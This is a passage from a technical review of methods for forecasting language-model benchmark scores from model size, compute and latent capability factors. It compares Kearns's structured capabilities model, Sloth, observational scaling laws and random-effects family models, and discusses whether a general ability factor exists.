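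Making size an input to capability can rank models differently from subtracting its effect. Suppose one model has 1 billion parameters and a remainder of 1, and another has 100 billion parameters and a remainder of 0. With w at 0.5, size gives the larger model a capability lead of 2.30, which the difference in remainders reduces to 1.30. If a researcher instead subtracted the effect of size from the scores, the smaller model would come out ahead by 1. That would correctly identify it as the better model for its size, but the larger model will still get the higher scores.

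Education researchers have used the same structure since the 1980s. Chen and colleagues call it latent regression and cite PISA and TIMSS, two international comparisons of school students, as examples. In these studies, a student's group, such as gender or ethnicity, can shift the expected level of ability, but the chance of answering a question correctly depends only on ability.

A related type of model also lets the group affect particular questions directly. Researchers use it to find questions that work differently for two groups of equal ability, such as questions about a reading passage on a topic one group knows better. Kearns's model has no such direct effect, so it assumes that two AI models with the same capabilities have the same expected score on every benchmark, whatever their sizes. This assumption could fail if a benchmark's questions had leaked and larger models were better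 at memorizing them. The forecasts for large models on that benchmark would then be too low.

*AI Cartography* (2026) uses a similar specification for answers to individual questions. Each language model has one ability that applies across benchmarks and another specific to each benchmark. Log size has a separate effect on each ability, and a residual term covers the variation that size does not explain.

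The coefficient w does not measure the causal effect of adding parameters. Kearns describes size as an upstream cause of capability to motivate the model, but says that the data are purely observational and cannot support causal claims. If larger models usually have more training tokens or better data, w includes those effects. A forecaster can accept this as long as the association remains stable. If developers began to train small models much more intensively, forecasts based on the old coefficient would underestimate those models until their own scores became available.

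### When size should improve a forecast

Kearns does not work out how much size should help. Standard statistics offers an answer for a simplified case, given here as an illustration that is not part of the thesis. The same problem arises when a national survey reaches only a few households in each county. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (Datta and Ghosh, 2012) explains how statisticians combine the county's own survey result with a prediction from a regression on other data, such as administrative records. For a language model, the known benchmark scores correspond to the survey result, and the model's size corresponds to the administrative records.

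Assume that there is only one capability and that p scores are already known. Each has a loading of 1 and an independent error with variance v. Size gives a guess at the capability, w log N, and this guess is off by the remainder u, which has variance t. The average of the known scores is also an estimate of the capability, and its error has variance v/p. The best combination of the two weights each in inverse proportion to its error variance, so the size-based guess receives a weight of

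(1/t) / (1/t + p/v) = v / (v + pt)

The average score gets the remaining weight. Datta and Ghosh write the weight as V / (V + A), where V is the error variance of the direct estimate and A is the variance around the regression. Setting V = v/p and A = t gives the formula above.

The table shows the weight for two levels of test noise. The last column assumes that t = v, that the guess from size is 1 and that the known scores average 2.

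| Known scores | Weight on size if t = v | Weight on size if v = 4t | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 4/9 | 1.83 |
| 18 | 1/19 | 2/11 | 1.95 |

Size therefore matters most when a model has few known scores or when the tests are noisy. It also matters more when models of the same size have similar capabilities, because t is then small.

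Knowing a model's size reduces the expected squared error of its capability estimate, compared with starting from the average capability of all models. The fractional reduction equals the weight multiplied by the share of capability differences that size explains. If that share is one half and t = v, the reduction is less than 3% after eighteen scores.

In Kearns's own prediction experiment, every model has known scores on 18 other subtasks. In the simplified case, size adds almost nothing to the prediction once that many scores are known. Any advantage over PCA would more plausibly come from the separate error term for each benchmark than from size.

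The real data differ from the simplified case in ways that could give size more weight. Kearns estimates five capabilities, so fewer scores measure each one. If every subtask measured a single capability and the 18 subtasks were spread evenly, each capability would have 3.6 scores, and the weight on size would be about 0.22 instead of 0.05. Errors that benchmarks share could also make size more useful, but only if the new task does not share them. All 19 subtasks are multiple-choice, so a model that handles this format badly will probably lose points on the hidden subtask too, and the known scores already reflect this.

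The calculation also assumes that t and v are known. Datta and Ghosh point out that a single figure for each county is not enough to estimate both, because only their sum can be estimated from the data. The same is true of a single score for each language model. If a model does better than its size suggests, it may be unusually capable, or the benchmark may happen to suit it. Scores on several benchmarks make it possible to tell these explanations apart, because higher capability raises scores on every benchmark that depends on it, while a benchmark-specific error affects only one.

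With no scores, the best guess for u is zero, so the structured capabilities model gives the same forecast for every model of a given size, as Owen's law does.

### Tying ability to compute, question by question

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, also place an unobserved ability between scale and scores, but they work with individual questions and measure scale by training compute:

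θ = a × log(FLOPs) + b

score = average over all questions of σ(d × (θ − z))

Each question has its own slope d and difficulty z, so the questions need not be equally hard. The constants a and b depend on how the developers trained the model, but Kearns estimates a single effect of size on each capability, shared by all models. Truong and colleagues first estimate each model's ability from its answers and then fit a line relating ability to log compute, whereas Kearns estimates the loadings and the effect of size together.

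The other innovation is to use the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, not just whether it answers correctly. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.45 is closer to success than one that gives it 0.05, even if both choose a wrong option. In a simulation with nearly noise-free probabilities, two test takers were enough to recover the questions' difficulties almost perfectly, while right-or-wrong answers required at least 64 test takers for comparable accuracy.

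The main experiment used models from DataDecide, a collection built to find out which training data work best. It includes 25 mixtures of training data, each used to train models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Counting versions saved during training, there were 6,612 models, all of which had answered the same 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

Truong and colleagues estimated the questions' difficulties and slopes from five randomly chosen data mixtures and kept the other 20 for testing. For the test mixtures, they used only 50 questions per benchmark, or 500 in total. They fitted each mixture's line to its smaller models, extended it to 1 billion parameters, and checked how often the forecasts identified the better of two mixtures. They repeated this for five random splits of the mixtures. Of the four tests of a forecast, this was the one that predicts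 a larger model of a known family.

The comparison method was a traditional scaling law that predicts loss from compute, then the benchmark score from loss. This law needs seven constants for each pair of model and benchmark. The new method did about as well as the best version of the traditional law on MMLU and on the easy and difficult versions of ARC. It was more reliable on four benchmarks of common sense and elementary science: CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA.

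It found no useful trend on the remaining three benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text), HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute this to questions that are too similar in difficulty. The standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on the difficult version of ARC. Questions that are nearly all equally hard provide little information about models much stronger or weaker than that level.

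The researchers also tested whether ability estimated on easy questions could predict results on hard ones. They split each benchmark into an easier and a harder half, then used ability estimated from the easier half to predict how scores on the harder half would rise with compute. They made the same kind of prediction from the easy version of ARC to the difficult one, and the ability estimates from the two versions had a correlation of 0.99. In the examples they show, the predicted curves were close to the actual ones. In a separate experiment with 12 models, abilities estimated from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, had a lower correlation, 0.80.

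The harder questions were new only to the models in the test set, since the researchers had already estimated their difficulty from the other five mixtures. The method therefore can't forecast scores on a benchmark on which no model has been tested. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this and add that difficulties estimated under one test setup may not hold under another.

The results support one part of Kearns's specification. On all ten benchmarks, ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, although the largest models had only 1 billion parameters. The results do not show that adding scale to known scores improves a forecast, because the traditional law also uses compute and the researchers did not test a version of their method without it. The comparison does suggest that an estimated ability can be a useful intermediate step between compute and scores when the budget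 allows only a few questions.

The separate constants for each data mixture also point to a weakness in using a single effect of size. Suppose one training recipe gains 0.4 units of capability for each unit of the natural log of model size and another gains 0.6, but Kearns's model uses the average, 0.5, for both. Even if its capability estimates for a small model from each recipe are right, its forecasts for models ten times larger will be 0.23 units too high for the first recipe and 0.23 too low for the second.

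## The case for an efficiency term for each model family

Ruan and colleagues collected the sizes, training tokens and scores of 77 raw networks from 21 families. Three of them show how far apart models of nearly equal scale can be:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (FLOPs) | MMLU | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 7.0 | 2.5 | 1.06 × 10²³ | 0.31 | 0.34 |
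| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 2.4 | 1.01 × 10²³ | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Yi 6B | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.08 × 10²³ | 0.64 | 0.16 |

A law based on parameters or compute would predict almost the same scores for all three. On MMLU, CodeLlama scores barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing, far behind the other two. On HumanEval the order reverses, and Yi scores about half as high as the others. Training data explain at least part of this. CodeLlama's developers trained Llama 2 7B further on code, which raised its HumanEval score from 0.13 to 0.34 but lowered its MMLU score from 0.44 to 0.31.

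Some gaps are much larger. Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 0.44 on MMLU, while BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters and about 330 times the compute, scored 0.31. The true difference in compute is smaller, because Phi's developers used text that other models had generated, and the figures leave out the compute used to generate it.

Kearns's model assigns such differences to the remainder u, which is specific to each language model, so they do not affect the forecast for an untested model in the same family. But models in the same family often deviate in the same direction. CodeLlama 13B scored 0.33 on MMLU and Qwen 14B scored 0.68, a gap similar to the one between the 7B models. If the method includes a term for the family, a forecaster who has tested a family's small model can use its deviation to improve forecasts for the others.

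Three methods do, and they differ in how much they allow to vary between families.

| Method | Specific to each family | Shared by all families |
|---|---|---|
| Observational scaling laws (Ruan and colleagues) | Slope and intercept for each capability | Weights that link capabilities to benchmarks |
| Sloth (Maia Polo and colleagues) | Intercept for each capability | Slopes, loadings and link functions |
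| Latent variable framework (Cai and colleagues) | Intercept for each capability, treated as a random draw | Slopes, loadings and the distribution of the intercepts |

### A separate line for each family

In an observational scaling law, each family has its own straight line from compute to capability:

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

Here S is a capability, C is training compute, and θ_f and ν_f are the slope and intercept of family f. With three capabilities, which Ruan and colleagues use by default, each family has three such lines. The rest of the model is the same for all families:

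B_i = γ_i · S

σ⁻¹(E) = β · S + α

In the first equation, B_i is the score on standard benchmark i, and the weights γ_i come from PCA. In the second, E is the score on a new task, and σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the S-shaped link function. Neither equation contains f, so two models with the same capabilities get the same forecast on every task, even if one needed ten times more compute to reach those capabilities.

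Suppose there is a single capability. At 10²² FLOPs, family A has a capability of 2 and family B has 2.6. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.0 in family A and 0.8 in family B. B starts ahead because it has a higher intercept, but its slope is lower, so A catches up at 10²⁵ FLOPs, where both families reach 5.

The lines can also express one family's capability in terms of another family's compute. The B model trained with 10²² FLOPs has a capability of 2.6, which family A reaches at 10^22.6, or about 4 × 10²² FLOPs. Family A therefore needs about four times as much compute to match the B model. Ruan and colleagues use Llama 2 as the reference family and plot all models by their Llama 2 equivalent compute for the task in question.

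The reported evidence for the straight lines is that log compute explains more than 90% of the variance in the first capability within each family compared. This evidence is weaker for families with few models, because a line fits two points perfectly and will usually fit three rising points well.

The small number of models also makes the lines hard to extrapolate. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the capability of Llama 2 70B from the 7B and 13B models. Meta trained all three on 2 trillion tokens, so compute rises in proportion to size. The base-10 logarithm of compute grows by 0.27 from 7B to 13B and by 0.73 from 13B to 70B, so the forecaster has to extend the line by 2.7 times the distance between the two known points. If the scores overstate the 13B model's capability by 0.1, the forecast for the 70B model will be 0.37 too high, because the error raises both the starting point and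 the slope. With a slope known from other families, the forecaster could average the two small models' levels, and the same error would raise the forecast by only 0.05.

A family of three to five models gives weak estimates of both terms, and a slope can't be estimated from a single model. When Ruan and colleagues extrapolated from compute within single families, they typically needed at least five models. Even then, accuracy varied by task. Forecasts for Qwen1.5 and OPT, two of the largest families in the collection, were each accurate on one task and poor on another.

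Their main forecasts avoid this difficulty because they use a model's scores on standard benchmarks to calculate its capabilities, and then use those capabilities to predict its score on another task. The family lines are needed only to convert the result into compute, so the method also works for GPT-4, whose training compute is secret. But a developer who is still planning a model has no scores to start from.

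### Shared slopes and a family intercept

Maia Polo and colleagues presented a method for this case at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. Sloth, short for "skills scaling laws", uses the same slopes for every family and gives each family only an intercept for each capability:

θ = a_f + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ (log N × log D)

θ is one capability, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and a_f the family's intercept. The equation comes from economics, where researchers use it to estimate how much firms produce from given amounts of labor and capital and how efficient each firm is. In Sloth, parameters and tokens are the inputs and the family takes the place of the firm. Its intercept absorbs everything else that siblings have in common, such as data quality and post-training.

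The capabilities then determine the scores:

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(λ · θ + b)

Each benchmark has its own floor g, loadings λ and constant b, which are the same for all families. In the simple version, σ is the logistic curve. In the flexible version, Maia Polo and colleagues replace it with a small neural network for each benchmark. They keep the network's weights non-negative, so a higher input never lowers the predicted score. A learned curve can fit a benchmark whose scores rise unevenly, but they warn that it may extrapolate badly to models very different from those in the data.

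Suppose there is one capability, with slopes of 0.5 for log parameters (in billions), 0.3 for log tokens (in trillions) and 0.05 for their product, using natural logarithms. Two families each have an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. These resources contribute

0.5 × 2.079 + 0.3 × 2.708 + 0.05 × 2.079 × 2.708 = 2.134

to the capability of each model. The benchmark has four options, a loading of 1 and a constant of −2. Family A's model scores 0.70, which is 60% of the way from chance to the maximum. Since σ⁻¹(0.6) is 0.405, its capability must be 2.405, and the family's intercept is 2.405 − 2.134 = 0.271.

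For a model with 70 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, the resources contribute 3.512 to capability. Adding family A's intercept gives a capability of 3.783 and a predicted score of 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(1.783) = 0.89. The table compares this with family B, whose small model scores 0.55. The last row is for a second benchmark, which has no answer options, a loading of 0.6 and a constant of −1.5.

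| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the 8B model | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Family intercept | 0.27 | −0.54 |
| Forecast for the 70B model | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Forecast for the 70B model on the second benchmark | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Neither family has been tested on the second benchmark, but the forecasts are possible because other families' results have already fixed its loading and constant. With several capabilities, one score is not enough. Estimating three intercepts, for example, requires at least three scores on benchmarks with different loadings. Each version of the Leaderboard has six benchmarks, so one small model can supply these scores.

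Sharing also reduces the number of quantities to estimate. For 12 benchmarks and three capabilities, Maia Polo and colleagues give this number as 69 + 3f, where f is the number of families. This comes to 228 for the 53 families in their data. A law with a shared compute slope but a separate intercept for each family on each benchmark has 672.

An efficiency term for each family assumes that families differ only in their intercepts. The CodeLlama and Qwen scores on MMLU show how this can fail. After conversion to the unbounded scale with a floor of 0.25, CodeLlama 7B is 2.28 units behind Qwen 7B, but the gap between the largest models in the two families is only 0.99. Compute is nearly equal within each pair. A forecast from CodeLlama 7B that assumed Qwen's gain from scale would have given CodeLlama 70B a score of 0.39, far below its actual 0.60. This is a rough comparison on one benchmark,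 not a test of Sloth itself, and CodeLlama 7B's score is so close to chance that a small error in it changes the estimated capability considerably.

The product term lets slopes differ between families in only one way, through the number of training tokens. In the example, the slope for log parameters is 0.5 + 0.05 × log D, so families with more training tokens gain more from additional parameters. Maia Polo and colleagues added the term after seeing this pattern on MMLU-Pro and BBH. Scores barely rose with size in the Pythia family, which had little training data, but rose steeply in Qwen2, which had much more. However, when Cai and colleagues estimated the same term for four capabilities, it was clearly positive only for instruction following. It was slightly negative for common sense and indistinguishable from zero for the other two. They suggest letting the slopes vary by family in future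 work.

In Sloth, all models in a family also share one intercept, with no separate term for the individual model. If a family's small model is unusually good for reasons that do not apply to a larger one, Sloth treats the difference as a family effect and forecasts too high a score for the larger model. Kearns's u can represent such an exception. Ruan and colleagues also list variation within families as a limitation of their own method.

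### Family effects as random draws

Cai and colleagues keep Sloth's equation for capability but treat the family intercepts as draws from a normal distribution:

a_f ~ Normal(0, Σ)

The average family has an effect of zero. Σ contains the variances of the family effects, which are set to 1 for each capability, and the correlations between those effects.

One reason to treat each family's efficiency as a random effect is that the families in the data are small, averaging fewer than two models each, with none larger than eight. Sloth estimates each family's intercept from that family alone, so a single lucky score can distort it. A random effect pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, just as the survey statisticians' formula combines a county's own result with a regression. Suppose a small model's scores put its family's effect at 0.27, with an error variance of 0.25. If all the distributions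 are normal and family effects have mean 0 and variance 1, this estimate gets a weight of 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the family effect becomes 0.22. With four equally informative models in the family, the weight would be 0.94.

The correlations in Σ let the model use a family's effect on one capability to predict its effect on another. The estimated correlation between the family effects for logical reasoning and mathematics is above 0.5. If a new family has been tested only on mathematics and is one unit above average, the best guess for its effect on logical reasoning is more than half a unit above average. Sloth does not link the intercepts in this way, so it would need a score that depends on logical reasoning.

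The second change concerns the scores. Sloth predicts a single value, roughly the median, whereas Cai and colleagues predict a whole distribution:

score ~ Beta(φμ, φ(1 − μ))

The beta distribution covers only values between 0 and 1, so it suits scores that are shares of correct answers. Its mean μ comes from the same curve as in the simple version of Sloth, and φ describes how closely scores on a given benchmark cluster around the mean. The variance is μ(1 − μ) / (1 + φ). With a mean of 0.8 and φ of 99, the standard deviation is 0.04.

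With these distributions, Cai and colleagues can attach a prediction interval to each forecast. They repeat three steps many times:

1. Draw a set of slopes, loadings and other shared quantities from the range that the data support.
2. Draw a family effect that is consistent with the scores of the family's tested models.
3. Draw a score from the resulting beta distribution.

The interval covers the middle 95% of the simulated scores. Its width came mostly from the scatter of scores on each benchmark and little from uncertainty about the slopes, loadings and family effects, so more data of the same kind would not narrow it much. The intervals were widest for GPQA and MuSR, where scores do not rise steadily with size. A variant in which φ depends on parameters and tokens narrowed some intervals and widened others.

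The same simulations can compare families directly. For Yi-1.5 and its chat version, the estimated effects differed clearly in instruction following but hardly at all in the other capabilities. A forecaster can use such results to give the probability that one family is better than another at a particular skill, accounting for the small number of models in each family.

Cai and colleagues also tested the statistical method on artificial data with known true values, using 100 to 200 families and 8 or 10 benchmarks. The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes contained the true value in 91% to 100% of cases, but those for some of the benchmark constants did so much less often, in one case only 53% of the time. This is partly reassuring, since developers would most want to know the slopes, but the artificial data followed the model's equations exactly, and real scores may not.

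### A family with no scores

Sloth usually needs at least one tested model from a family, because the intercept is otherwise unknown. Maia Polo and colleagues also fit a version with one intercept for all families, which removes this requirement but also the distinction between families.

Under the random-effects approach, the forecast starts from the average family, and the spread among past families determines its uncertainty. In the earlier example, an average family's 70-billion-parameter model would score 0.86 on the first benchmark. If the family effect has a standard deviation of 1, the 95% range for the model's expected score is 0.54 to 0.98, not counting scatter in the benchmark itself. After testing one small model from family A reduces the variance of the family effect to 0.2, the range narrows to 0.78 to 0.95.

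Two untested families with the same resources get the same forecast, as they do under Owen's law, but this forecast also comes with an estimate of how large its error could be.

That indication is reliable only if new families resemble past ones. Cai and colleagues describe families as a working grouping, not a random sample from a population of possible families. Training methods also improve. If they continue to improve at close to the rate estimated in the Rosetta Stone paper, the average effect of next year's families will be above zero, and forecasts based on past families will be too low. Testing one model from a new family would correct much of this error, since its scores would reflect the improvement. The experiments on held-out families can show how large the errors are in practice, with and without a tested model from the same family.

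### What the estimated capabilities mean

The scores alone are not enough to interpret a family's intercepts as a profile, such as strong in reasoning but weak in knowledge, because more than one set of capabilities can produce the same scores. Statisticians call this problem a lack of identifiability.

Suppose a model has capabilities of 2 in reasoning and 1 in knowledge, and a benchmark has loadings of 0.5 and 0.3 on them. The capabilities contribute 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3 to the score. If we replace the two capabilities with their sum, 3, and their difference, 1, and change the loadings to 0.4 and 0.1, the contribution is still 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.3. The same replacement works for every model and benchmark, so we cannot tell from the scores which pair of capabilities is the real one.

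In general, one can multiply the table of loadings L by any invertible matrix M and the capabilities θ by its inverse:

(LM)(M⁻¹θ) = Lθ

Maia Polo and colleagues prove that this is the only ambiguity in the simple version of Sloth, provided that the data are rich enough and the capabilities have a mean of zero and fixed variances and correlations. If the capabilities must also be uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, M can only be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. If each model is a point on a map with reasoning and knowledge as its axes, rotating the axes changes the coordinates without moving the points. The proof does not cover the flexible version, in which the link functions are also unknown.

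Changing the axes that define the capabilities doesn't change any predicted score, because the slopes and family intercepts change along with the capabilities. But a statement about a single capability, such as how much it depends on model size or which family has more of it, is true only for one choice of axes.

Maia Polo and colleagues first fit the model without constraints, then look for a rotation in which each benchmark depends mainly on a few capabilities. The rotation can leave the capabilities correlated. They then inspect the loadings to name the capabilities. With three capabilities, one was recognizably instruction following. With two, it merged with other skills, and with four, the interpretation no longer held.

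Cai and colleagues choose among the equivalent solutions by using one anchor benchmark for each of four capabilities: MATH, IFEval, HellaSwag and BBH. This approach does not worsen the fit. It sets 12 loadings to zero and four variances to 1, and because these 16 conditions match the number of entries in M, they normally only select one of the equivalent solutions. A model with six capabilities scored slightly better on a standard criterion, but three of the six were highly correlated and the researchers kept four.

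The two groups' conclusions about reasoning and mathematics show why the choice matters. Maia Polo and colleagues found that reasoning depended mainly on model size and only a little on training tokens. Cai and colleagues found that mathematics capability had a coefficient of 0.77 for log tokens and 0.43 for log size. The first group's reasoning capability combines mathematics with science questions, logic puzzles and long stories, while the second group defines mathematics capability by the MATH benchmark. The data also differ, so the definitions may not explain the whole disagreement. But a developer who wanted to improve "reasoning" could conclude from the first study that it is better to add parameters, and from the second that it is better to add data.

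Cai and colleagues checked their choice of anchors by refitting the model with two other sets and found similar loadings. Both sets included MATH, however, so the check gives little evidence of how the mathematics results would change under a different definition.

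## Is the dominant factor in benchmark scores model size or general ability?

A factor model fitted to benchmark scores usually contains one factor that raises nearly all of them. Ilić and Gignac treat this factor as a general ability, similar to the general factor in human intelligence tests. Kearns argues that it mostly reflects the number of parameters in the models being tested. If Kearns is right, a capability estimate based only on scores would add little to a forecast that already uses model size.

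### The evidence for a general ability

Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities and assigned each Leaderboard test to one of its abilities, such as fluid reasoning or quantitative knowledge. No factor model that divided the tests this way fitted acceptably. The one that did fit had one factor for all tests, which they named Artificial General Ability, and another for reading, writing and domain knowledge combined.

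The tests' average loading on the general factor was 0.81. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, so the general factor explained 65.6% of the variance in scores. The 85% that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report may come from an earlier analysis that Ilić published alone in 2023.

Parameter count explained 25% of the general factor's variance, with diminishing returns at larger sizes, so through this factor it would account for about 16% of the variance in a typical test (0.656 × 0.25). On these figures, parameter count explains less than half of what the tests have in common. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or acquired expertise.

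*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also reports a single general factor, including on the Leaderboard's second set of benchmarks. The one-factor model fitted that set well only after four rounds of changes that let pairs of benchmarks share some error. GPQA and MMLU-Pro were one pair, probably because both require a lot of factual knowledge. The estimated factor had a reliability of 0.79, so about a fifth of its variance was noise. Model size could therefore explain only about 79% of the variance in such estimates, even if it completely determined the underlying ability.

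Kearns's suspicion rests partly on the comprehension factor that Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) identified in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. This factor correlated at 0.70 with log parameter count, so size explained 49% of its variance. But the factor was hardly dominant, since it accounted for only 33% of the variance that the tasks shared. The factor model also fitted poorly, as one would expect with only 29 language models, so it is weak evidence for either side.

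### How much agreement remains without size

Holding model size constant lowered the average correlation among Kearns's 19 BBH subtasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. If the dominant factor reflected only size, it should have disappeared.

A simplified calculation shows how much of the original agreement this leaves. Suppose that size explains the same share h of the variance in every subtask. The correlation that remains after removing size is then

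(0.64 − h) / (1 − h)

This equals 0.48 when h is 0.31, well within the 12% to 52% range that Kearns found for individual subtasks. Size would then contribute 0.31 to the average correlation of 0.64 among subtasks, and something other than parameter count would contribute the remaining 0.33, or about half.

Kearns also calculated the first eigenvalue of the scores, which measures how much variance lies along their strongest common direction. It fell from 11.70 to 9.34 after the adjustment, but one direction still dominates. The eigenvalues of an ordinary correlation table for 19 subtasks add up to 19, so this would be a fall from about 62% of the total to 49%.

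Some of the remaining agreement may reflect the number of training tokens. The result is therefore evidence that the factor is not parameter count, but weaker evidence that it is not scale in a broader sense that includes training tokens.

### What divided the dominant factor

Kearns's main experiment compared four five-factor models on the scores of 4,395 language models. Two used the raw scores, and two used scores converted to an unbounded scale. In each pair, one factor model treated a language model's size as an input to its capabilities, and the other left size out.

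An analysis of raw scores that left out model size produced a single factor that explained 72% of the shared variance and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. The full structured capabilities model, which used converted scores and included size, produced no such factor. Its two large factors explained 41% and 36%, and a third explained 14%. Kearns concluded that including size had shown the general factor to be "illusory".

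However, this comparison changes two things at once. Kearns also reports the results for converted scores without size:

| Factor model | Shared variance explained by the largest factors | R² of each factor with log size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, no size | 72%, 16% | 0.47, 0.42 |
| Converted scores, no size | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.53, 0.37, 0.39 |
| Converted scores, with size | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.38, 0.55, 0.42 |

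The dominant factor had already split before size was added to the model, and adding it barely changed the shares, so converting the scores explains the split. Kearns gives no shares for the remaining combination, raw scores with size, which would have shown the effect of size alone.

The last column also suggests that the full model does not separate capability from size, since all three large factors still follow size about as closely as the supposed proxy did. This is by design, because the model treats size as an input to capability and does not remove its influence.

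The conversion could split a factor for reasons that have little to do with distinct abilities, because it stretches differences near the chance level, where scores are mostly noise. The three factors also emerge at different model sizes. The first appears in the smallest models and depends on tasks such as counting objects and reading a table. The second depends on detecting sarcasm and judging causes. The third appears mostly in the largest models and depends on following objects through a series of swaps. Kearns interprets the factors as three capabilities, but they could partly be three levels of difficulty, because tasks that become solvable at similar sizes will have similar patterns of scores.

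Even a real split would not rule out a general ability, because Kearns's factors can correlate with each other. Suppose three tests load at 0.9 on one factor, three others load at 0.9 on a second, and the two factors correlate at 0.8. Each factor explains half of the shared variance, so neither dominates. But tests from different groups still correlate at about 0.65 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8), and in a PCA of the same data the first component would explain 76% of the variance. Whether one dimension dominates can therefore depend on the analyst's choice of method.

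Kearns reports each factor's share of variance but not the correlations between factors, which are probably substantial. Two factors with R² values of 0.38 and 0.55 against size would correlate at about 0.46 even if size were all they had in common.

### Why the fit measures disagree

Kearns's other argument is that adding size gives a better statistical description of the data. For the two models with converted scores, the results depend on the type of measure:

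| Measure | Better when | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | Lower | 1,547 | 2,127 |
| CFI | Higher | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA | Lower | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| SRMR | Lower | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| AIC | Lower | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC | Lower | 222,703 | 219,439 |

The first four measure how closely a model reproduces the observed correlations, and all four are better when size is left out. AIC and BIC improve when a model makes the data more probable and worsen with each extra parameter, and both are better when size is included. Kearns found the same disagreement between measures when using raw scores. By the usual conventions, all four models fit acceptably, since their CFI is above 0.90 and their RMSEA and SRMR are below 0.10.

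The closeness measures get worse when size is added because the model must then reproduce each subtask's correlation with size as well as the correlations among the 19 subtasks. It has only five coefficients for the 19 additional correlations, which leaves 14 new constraints. If size affected scores only through the five capabilities, these constraints should raise χ² by roughly 14, but it rose by 580. This difference is only a rough guide because the two statistical models are fitted to different sets of correlations, and with thousands of models in the sample, even small errors produce a large χ². Still, the increase suggests that size affects some subtasks in ways that the five capabilities do not capture.

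The improvement in AIC and BIC depends on what the likelihood covers. If it covered the sizes as well as the scores, the model with size would have 4,395 more numbers to account for, and its AIC would normally be thousands of points higher. The gap between BIC and AIC also reveals the number of parameters, because

BIC − AIC = d × (ln m − 2)

where d is the number of parameters and m is the number of language models. This gives 104 parameters without size and 109 with it. The five extra parameters are the effects of size on the five capabilities, and none describes how the sizes themselves vary. The software therefore almost certainly took the sizes as given and calculated the probability of the scores conditional on them.

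On that reading, the AIC and BIC comparisons tested whether the five effects of size are zero. The drop of 3,295 in AIC means that twice the log-likelihood rose by 0.75 per language model. For normally distributed data, we would expect roughly this gain if the R² between size and the scores as a whole were 1 − e^(−0.75) = 0.53. The highest R² between size and any single factor in the full model is close to that, at 0.55.

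AIC and BIC thus confirm that size and scores are strongly related, which nobody disputes. They would improve whether the dominant factor were merely a proxy for size or a real ability that larger models have more of, so they can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

### A general factor that rises with size

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues studied nearly the same population of models, 4,287 in all, but used answers to more than 20,000 individual questions from all six benchmarks in the Leaderboard's second version. Their data are broader than Kearns's because they include five benchmarks besides BBH, two of which, IFEval and MATH, are not multiple-choice. They could not feasibly fit a statistical model to all the questions at once, so they drew a small sample from each benchmark and repeated the analysis for 400 samples.

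Four of the six structures compared show what a general factor contributes. AUC is the probability that a model of the data assigns a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Structure | CFI | AUC for held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| One unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.76 | 0.90 |
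| General factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| General factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The structure with unrelated benchmark factors predicted held-out answers as well as any other, because a factor estimated from a model's answers on one benchmark already includes the model's general ability. But it could not explain why models that do well on one benchmark do well on the others. The researchers preferred the third structure, a bifactor model, which did well at both predicting answers and reproducing the correlations between benchmarks. The fourth reproduced the correlations better but predicted answers much worse, a sign of overfitting.

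When the researchers shuffled questions between benchmarks, the bifactor model's CFI fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80, so much of its good fit comes from its flexibility rather than from real differences between the benchmarks. Bifactor models also tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and the researchers note that nobody has studied whether they do so for language models.

The researchers then estimated how each factor changes with size, controlling for the type of post-training and for who submitted the model:

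| Factor | Change for ten times more parameters | Reliability of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BBH | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 |

According to these estimates, larger models do better on BBH almost entirely because they have more general ability. The same is true of most other benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is the main exception, perhaps because it tests knowledge across many subjects and larger models can store more facts. This pattern is close to what Kearns proposed, except that here a general factor is the main link between size and scores.

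It would be easy to read the reliability of 0.97 as meaning that the general factor is 97% size. In fact it measures how much the slope changes from one sample of questions to another:

reliability = slope² / (slope² + variance of the slope between samples)

This implies that the slope for the general factor typically varied by about 0.18 around its average of 1.05, while the slope for MMLU-Pro varied by about 0.45 around its average of 0.52. The estimate for MMLU-Pro, the one exception, is therefore much less certain.

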